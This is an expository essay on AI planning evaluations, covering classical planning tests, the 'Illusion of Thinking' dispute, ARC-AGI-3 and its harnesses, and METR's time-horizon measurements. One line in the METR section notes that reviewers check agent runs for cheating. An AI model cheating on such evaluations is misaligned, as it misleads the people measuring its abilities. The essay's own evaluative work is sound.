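Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, although it wrote much more reasoning to solve them. One possible explanation is that it recognised some of the domains anyway and could use what it had learned about them in training. Google lets users read at least part of Gemini's reasoning, and in it Corrêa and colleagues found that the model regularly identified four of the scrambled domains from their structure: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For example, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban.

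The model's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the other four, which it never named. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the total should have fallen more in the domains it didn't name. The equal drops are good evidence that the model can work from the formal rules alone, but they aren't conclusive, because the visible reasoning may be incomplete and a model could use a familiar pattern without naming it.

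The scrambled versions of two domains also show that results from single attempts are noisy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with meaningless names than with sensible ones, and its predecessor solved four more block puzzles with meaningless names.

#### The price of a plan

The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on such chips just to load. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where they solved more tasks.

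This way of planning is therefore no advance on classical search when both are given equal compute. Some of the compute can be saved, because a model can write a planning program once instead of reasoning through every task. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write and repeatedly improve such programs, at an average cost of $1.82 per domain. The finished programs solved each new task in about half a second, with plans nearly as short as those of the best planners.

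### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had reached a much bleaker conclusion about an earlier group of reasoning models. The researchers tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without limit: the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, swapping red and blue checkers, and crossing a river. A simulator checked every move.

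On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds solved almost none. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Even when given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

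Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests instead in a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections.

#### Some puzzles had no solution

In the river puzzle, several actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later retest, gives the condition for a solution. With $N$ pairs and room for $k$ people, the puzzle is solvable only if

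$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1$$

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in the larger river-crossing puzzles, so those with more than five pairs had no solution. The simulator still scored every answer to the unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

This was a mistake, but it can't explain the results for smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle solvable in 11 moves, and made its first illegal move after about four. Yet it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer large river puzzles in its training data.

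#### The answers were too long

A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens (word fragments), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, when the answer needs only a few thousand tokens, and suggests that they chose to stop early. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model wrote that it was cutting the list of moves short to keep it from getting too long.

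Small errors may matter more than the limit. If a model writes each token correctly with probability $p$, it writes $T$ tokens without a mistake with probability $p^T$. The solution for eight disks has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The whole answer would be correct 77% of the time with 99.99% accuracy per token, but only 8% of the time with 99.9% accuracy, so a small difference in reliability can look like a collapse in reasoning.

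#### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could have discovered it, because the program is a common textbook exercise.

The two sides' evidence fits together quite well. The models had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't carry it out for hundreds of moves, so giving them the method didn't help. The failure is still relevant, even though the difficulty wasn't in finding a plan, because following a known procedure and keeping track of one's place in it are also executive functions.

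#### What later tests found

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that models' performance collapsed no later when they could act in the puzzle environment than when they had to write out the whole solution at once. Feedback from the environment might have helped them correct slips, but they kept to a single course of action and succeeded only if it happened to be the right one.

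Newer models can gain a lot from feedback. On 84 logic puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% when it gave a single answer and 56.0% when it could repeatedly check and correct its work. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%.

The size at which models fail has also increased. In Corrêa's test, GPT-5 wrote a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps without any feedback, so reasoning models as a class have no fixed limit of a few hundred moves. The drop in reasoning effort doesn't seem to be general either. Monti and colleagues looked for it on another puzzle, but their models wrote more as the puzzle grew.

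### Shortest plans

A valid plan can be much longer than the shortest one. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently put every block on the table before building the goal, which wastes moves. Bohnet and colleagues therefore tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan, using block puzzles for which a formula gives that plan's length.

In one of the smaller puzzles, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. Moving a block takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down, so moving these ten takes 20. Moving block 3 onto block 16 takes two more, for a total of 22. Gemini found this plan, although the prompt listed the positions of the 50 blocks in random order and the model first had to work out how they were stacked.

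The test had several series of puzzles. In one, the towers became taller and more numerous while the number of goal blocks rose. Gemini found the shortest plan for 16 of 33 puzzles, the longest of them with 536 steps. In a series with ever taller towers, it solved 13 of 48, always with the shortest plan. In a series with more and more goal blocks, it solved 14 of 43 and found the shortest plan for 9. (The paper's text gives a success rate of about 58% for this series, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

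LAMA solved fewer puzzles in each of these series, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved almost none. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the language model outperforms classical planners here. But they gave the planners only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa's test. A short program written for their puzzles would also solve all of them without search, by clearing the goal blocks one tower at a time.

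Gemini's results are more informative on puzzles where that routine is no longer the best. It found far fewer shortest plans when two goal blocks shared a tower. In these puzzles, a planner can save moves by putting the upper goal block straight onto the new tower instead of on the table. Gemini's valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. It seems to have had one good strategy for the simpler puzzles and a wasteful one to fall back on. A planner that searched for the shortest plan would not have depended on a ready-made strategy.

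Adding constraints also makes planning problems harder for models. Mantenoglou and colleagues asked models for shortest plans under constraints, such as never letting a certain block touch the table. With one constraint, o3 found the shortest plan for 76% of the block puzzles. With three constraints it did so for 30%, and with ten for none. GPT-5 and the other models also did worse as the tasks gained constraints. In another domain, some of the invalid plans contained basic errors. For example, o3 tried to pick up a box it wasn't facing, and DeepSeek-R1 ignored one of the constraints.

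DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contains much that looks like planning, such as setting subgoals, looking ahead and revising earlier decisions. But the model looks for one plan that works and then tries to shorten it, rather than keeping several alternatives open and comparing them, as a systematic search would. DeepSeek-R1 is a 2025 model, and later ones may do better. Corrêa and colleagues, whose tests include models from 2026, still think that classical planners have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

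### A corridor with one box

Monti and colleagues simplified Sokoban to straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. A corridor of ten squares has one solution, which is to move eight times in the same direction, so the only difficulty is getting the number of moves right.

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B tried to solve corridors of up to 100 squares. They did well on short corridors, got worse beyond about 25 moves, and solved almost none of the longest. In many failures on long corridors, they repeated the same move or piece of reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

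Monti and colleagues attribute most errors to counting. The model processes the corridor as a long row of identical symbols and can lose count at any of them. If it has a 2% chance of losing count at each square, it gets through 25 squares 60% of the time and 100 squares only 13% of the time. They also used GPT-5-mini to describe the corridor to a classical planner, which found the moves. This helped only modestly, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong.

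The evidence does not establish the fundamental constraint on planning ahead that the study's abstract describes. A corridor requires no choice between alternatives, and a planner with the wrong map will fail however well it plans. Corrêa's tasks avoided this problem because their PDDL descriptions list every square and its neighbors, so the model doesn't need to count. The study also did not test the strongest models of its time. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a model may fail a planning puzzle for reasons unrelated to planning.

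### Many requirements at once

Real planning problems are rarely written in PDDL. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 467 problems in ordinary language. They cover more than 30 types, including staff rotas, delivery routes, production schedules and emergency response. Each problem comes with a checklist of requirements the plan must meet.

GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of the requirements, but only 63% of its plans met all of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 88% and 53%. Occasional mistakes would produce about this gap. If a plan has six requirements and a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it has about a 61% chance of meeting all six. Breaking even one requirement can make a plan unusable, as when a hospital rota leaves a ward without a nurse.

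Problems with many requirements were the hardest. On those with at least 15 requirements, GPT-5.4 produced a fully correct plan 40% of the time and Gemini 20%. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failures came from a wrong calculation or assignment, 15% from missed requirements, and 11% from losing track of the plan as it developed.

These scores are less certain than Corrêa's because another language model graded each plan against its checklist. If the grader sometimes rejected requirements that a plan had met, this would lower the share of perfect plans much more than the share of requirements met.

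Zhao and colleagues also used similar problems for training. They trained a small open model by reinforcement learning on just 300 of them, and its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate trip-planning test, rose from 29% to 47%. It also got better at following complicated instructions unrelated to planning. This is some evidence of transfer, though from a weak starting point. Clear answers seem to matter for such training, since problems that were less likely to have a single best solution hardly improved instruction following.

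### What the task description supplies

In all these tests, the model is given the goal and the rules. Corrêa's tasks also meet the other assumptions in the formal definition of planning, so the model knows every fact at the start and every legal action works as described. The tests therefore measure planning and working memory, and also inhibition when the tempting move is wrong. They involve no goal setting and little flexibility, since no block slips and no tool stops working, as one does in Ye's experiment.

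Within these limits, the strong form of Kambhampati's claim no longer holds. The best language models of early 2026 could find long, valid plans without tools, even when the names in the problem were meaningless. A weaker form still holds, because nothing guarantees that a model's plan is correct. A classical planner that fails normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return one that looks right but contains an illegal move at step 300. Its users therefore still need a checker, which requires somebody to have written down the rules.

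Solving these tasks isn't in itself a step toward AGI, since classical planners have long solved many of them and can do nothing else. Now a program with broad knowledge and a command of ordinary language can solve them too. That combination could be far more useful to a billing department than a better planner. But all of these tests start with the facts, the actions and the goal already written down, and nobody has done that for the billing department.

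## Unfamiliar games in which the goal must be found

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, leaves out most of what formal planning problems supply. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and is told only which controls are available and that the aim is to win, not what the controls do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026 as the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

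According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player needs four abilities. The player has to explore, because information comes only from acting; infer rules that predict what each action will do; work out the goal; and plan a way to reach it, changing the plan when something unexpected happens. A classical planner is given a list of goal facts and has finished when the state contains all of them, whereas the player here has to discover that list.

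The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Quick reflexes don't help either, because nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine several rules. To keep the games different from one another, the designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

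### One game, move by move

One of the 25 public games has the label ls20. The screen shows a maze from above, with a small block that the player controls. There is also a marker on the floor, a frame with a pattern inside it, and a second pattern in the corner of the screen. A first attempt at the opening level might go as follows, on a simplified map:

1. The player presses the first key. The block moves up, and a bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter. The key probably means "up", and moving seems to use something up.
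2. The player presses the third key, and the block stays where it is. Either the key does nothing or the dark area beside the block is a wall.
3. The player presses the fourth key, and the block moves right. The keys now look like four directions, which makes the wall the better explanation for the previous move.
4. The player steers the block to the frame, but it can't enter. The pattern in the frame looks like the one in the corner turned on its side. Perhaps the two have to match.
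5. The player takes the block to the marker, the only object with no known purpose. When the block touches it, the pattern in the corner makes a quarter turn and now matches the one in the frame.
6. The player takes the shortest way back to the frame. This time the block enters, and the level ends.

The player had no specific goal to plan toward until the fourth step, and by the sixth the level was an easy, ordinary planning problem. Later levels also require changes to the pattern's colour or shape, so a player who has concluded that markers only rotate the pattern has to revise that rule. The bar limits how long the player can experiment, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out.

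Someone pressing keys at random would win this opening level about once in 355 attempts. The designers accept some luck at the start of a game, but their general standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### How the score compares systems with people

Luck was a bigger problem in a preview of the test in 2025. Each entry could take up to 96,000 steps per game, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains. The two leading entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The full test therefore penalises a system for using more actions than people do. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

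$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Taking twice as many actions as people thus earns 25%. The cap of 115% limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. For example, suppose people need 20 actions for each level of a five-level game:

| Level | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1 |
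| 2 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 5 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 26.7%, although the system completed four of the five levels. Perfect play on those four would have earned 66.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed.

The score counts only actions taken in the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, or simulate thousands of moves before making one, without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much compute.

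To set the human baseline, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 after finding that a lucky early choice could determine the lowest possible count in at least one level.

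momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that ARC Prize arranged the comparison to favour people. It kept only games that at least two testers had solved, and then took the baseline from those who succeeded. The published data partly support this. Across the public games, people made 342 attempts and completed every level in 145 of them, or 42%. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 succeeded. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

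People might have done better with more persistence. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although staff didn't ask people to finish until 20 minutes had passed. Still, a score of 100% represents a fairly good player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

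Even by that lower standard, the first AI systems were far behind. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which are unpublished but have to be sent to the companies' servers during testing. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the March 2026 release, with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%, all as rescored in April. Taking too many actions to complete levels can't explain such low scores. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that completed every level within the limit would score at least about 4%.

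OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for the model of that name, which was tested at only one reasoning-effort setting. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness.

Newer research systems are harder to place on this scale because they were tested on the 25 public games, which are easier and which developers can study in advance. *Schema* (September 2026) describes an agent that writes programs to represent the games, and *VISTA* (October 2026) adds a visual harness to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize leaves public games out of its official scores, and it has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. On December 4, ARC Prize plans to announce the results of its 2026 competition, which uses another 55 private games.

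#### Preparation and format

Some of the rise could come from preparation. Developers have had the public games since March and could generate huge numbers of similar ones for training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour codes in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. But the designers gave the semi-private games mostly different rules from the public ones, so practice would have to teach something fairly general to help much.

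The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of large grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that much of the difficulty came from the grids, which demand visual and spatial reasoning and take up far more of a model's context window.

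#### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes are better evidence that it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes one from the game s5i5: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan for two mechanisms, which Astra named by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded where the controls were or which way the player was facing.

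ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a route. It then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened, a check the robot arm with the slipping block also needed. The human testers had no such tools, so this run can't be compared directly with theirs.

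### What the two harnesses keep

The Standard harness is simple so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI examined the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and found that it lost information in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the visible reply, and it dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history can hold at most 42 frames.

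In ls20, a model might reason that the marker rotates the pattern and that the pattern has to match the frame. If it didn't put this in its visible reply, it would have to work it out again on the next move. After several dozen moves, it would no longer have the screen image from when it first touched the marker.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the context management that a model's developer designed. For Astra, it returns the model's earlier private reasoning to it with each new request and replaces the history with a summary when the conversation grows too long. OpenAI calls the summarizing step compaction and uses both features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex.

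ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
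| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More reasoning usually helped a great deal in runs with the Standard harness but hardly mattered in runs with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less, presumably because the model didn't have to keep reconstructing what it had already worked out.

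It isn't clear how much each feature contributed. OpenAI found that both helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but published only a combined score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that the handling of the history matters most. Running Astra with one feature at a time would settle this.

### Does the ability belong to the model?

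The adapter handles part of working memory. It keeps the state of the model's thinking from one move to the next and determines when to compress the history. With the Standard harness, Astra has to do this through its notes, so it must predict what it will need fifty moves later. The adapter doesn't supply a goal, a rule or a move, so Astra still has to explore, infer the goal and plan.

One reading of the results is that Astra has the ability, but the Standard harness hides it by imposing a handicap that has little to do with intelligence. People taking the test don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its customers use them that way.

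The other reading is that engineers supplied part of the ability from outside the model. If Astra could fully manage its own memory, good notes would have been enough. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides all the information needed. The adapter also makes the result harder to examine, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves.

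The adapter can't be the main reason for Astra's success. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. With much the same help, Astra solved nearly everything in the harder semi-private games. Astra also scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness. The newer model is clearly better at these games, but the scores don't show whether OpenAI achieved this with more compute, more practice on games or a new method.

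The adapter is also not a plan for particular games. A team at Duke University had earlier written a harness for the test using three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Astra's adapter, by contrast, worked on almost every game. Chollet accepts settings of this sort. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as allowing general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's API customers (those who connect their own software to its models), but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

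By the test of own control proposed earlier, the 99.9% score fairly measures what the whole system can do. The Standard score is more useful for finding where that ability comes from. The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra is much better at finding goals and planning than at deciding what it will need to remember. That may change, since the *ARC-AGI-3* paper expects the most general ideas in harnesses to become part of the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

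### A near-perfect score, but not AGI

Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 when it uses the adapter, meaning the test has almost no room left to measure further progress, but it still misses more than a third of the possible score with the Standard harness. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model "a meaningful step change" both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

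OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch, saying that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The article also reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection doesn't quite fit ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter's advantage there comes from what it preserves, not from clever wording.

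When ARC Prize released the games, it said that scoring near the maximum on them would not prove AGI, and it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Instead, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

It was much less efficient with money. The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved. Wages and computing bills aren't equivalent, but the comparison shows that counting actions misses a large difference in cost.

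### What the games don't test

ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Each level has one winning condition. The player may have to save moves or avoid losing a life, but these only limit how the player can reach that goal. The player never has to choose between two goals that can't both be met, such as fixing a company's billing fault by tonight and having every change reviewed first.

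The games also test whether a player can find a goal, which is different from setting one. The goal in ls20 is hidden, but a designer chose it in advance, and the level ends as soon as the player reaches it. Even the instruction to win comes from ARC Prize's prompt. With the billing problem, someone has to decide whether to refund the customers, correct the code or do both, without any equivalent of the level ending to show that the decision was right.

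In the games, the player sees the result of each action immediately, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one observation can establish a rule. At work, however, a wrong change to a tax rule might go unnoticed until the accounts close three months later. By then, dozens of other changes would have affected the same accounts, and the system would have to work out which change caused the error.

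## Long tasks and systems in use

An agent that repairs billing software may have to take hundreds of actions, and a single bad one can ruin the result. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task can get before agents usually fail. On its tests, that length grew from a few minutes in 2023 to more than a working day in 2026. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how agents perform in their own offices, and those results are much less impressive.

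### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, with generally the same instructions as the agents. The average time of those who succeed is the length of the task. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
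2. The model, in a harness, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, the predicted chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

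$$\frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

With a horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks require working memory and flexibility, but they also require programming knowledge, and the score doesn't separate the three.

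### The trend and its ceiling

The table shows how the horizon has grown. Every row except the last is based on a larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
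| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and its interval is so wide that the horizon could have doubled somewhere between two and six times in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the model's horizon, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.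 In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of about sixteen hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's time horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less dramatic, but it doesn't account for the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because above half an hour difficulty does rise with length in roughly the way METR assumed.

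The larger uncertainty is how well the horizon reflects performance on ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the results. Its human testers are new to each task, so they are slower than someone who knows the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard and the graph doesn't show how developers achieved the gains. He thinks much of the recent progress came from tools around the models, such as programs that run and verify code, and less from larger models. METR's data can't settle this, because the models had tools in every test it compared. When METR moved five models from one testing system to another, most of their horizons changed only modestly,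 but both systems provided tools. The trend therefore doesn't show how much of the progress came from a conceptual advance.

### Small error rates over many steps

As with the tokens in a long Tower of Hanoi solution, small error rates compound over an agent's steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any mistake is fatal, the agent has an even chance of finishing $n$ steps when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

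| Reliability per step | Steps with an even chance of finishing | Chance of finishing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% would hardly look better on a test of single steps, but it could handle jobs ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore rise steeply without an equally large change in the model.

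In practice, few mistakes end an attempt, because an agent can often repair them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then ends the attempt, so the agent gets as far as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Changing course after a mistake takes flexibility, so at least part of the growth probably came from better executive function.

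### Testing a constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's first results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $h$ is its half-life:

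$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, an agent that has worked on a task for four hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Its chance of success should be 80% when

$$t = 289 \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

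METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The interval around 289 minutes is wide, but even its lower end, 110 minutes, would predict 35.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton's formula adds a number $k$ for how the risk changes during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

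$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A $k$ of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower $k$ means the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. With $k = 0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 but still too long. Ord had expected this model's $k$ to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it wasn't. He suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

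The constant rate fits Mythos Preview better. From a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of about five hours, and METR's chart shows four. But METR's measurements stop being reliable at sixteen hours.

The choice of formula matters most for high reliability. For a horizon of 289 minutes, the constant rate predicts 99% success on tasks of about four minutes, while Hamilton's formula with $k = 0.6$ predicts 99% success only on tasks of fifteen seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows these horizons, although much useful work needs 99% reliability.

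GPT-5's results suggest that the risk of failure can fall during a long task without the agent becoming more careful, because an agent that gets through the first hours is more likely to be working on a task it can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed only once in 64 times. Much of the failure that looks random therefore comes from differences between tasks. Better checking would help with the mixed third, but the tasks GPT-5 always fails may need an ability it lacks.

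### Execution without planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model was given a table that assigned a number to every word. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge and instructions it needed, so any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

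Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. The accuracy of each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors there were in a model's record, the more new ones it made. The length of the record also contributed to the decline but didn't explain all of it.

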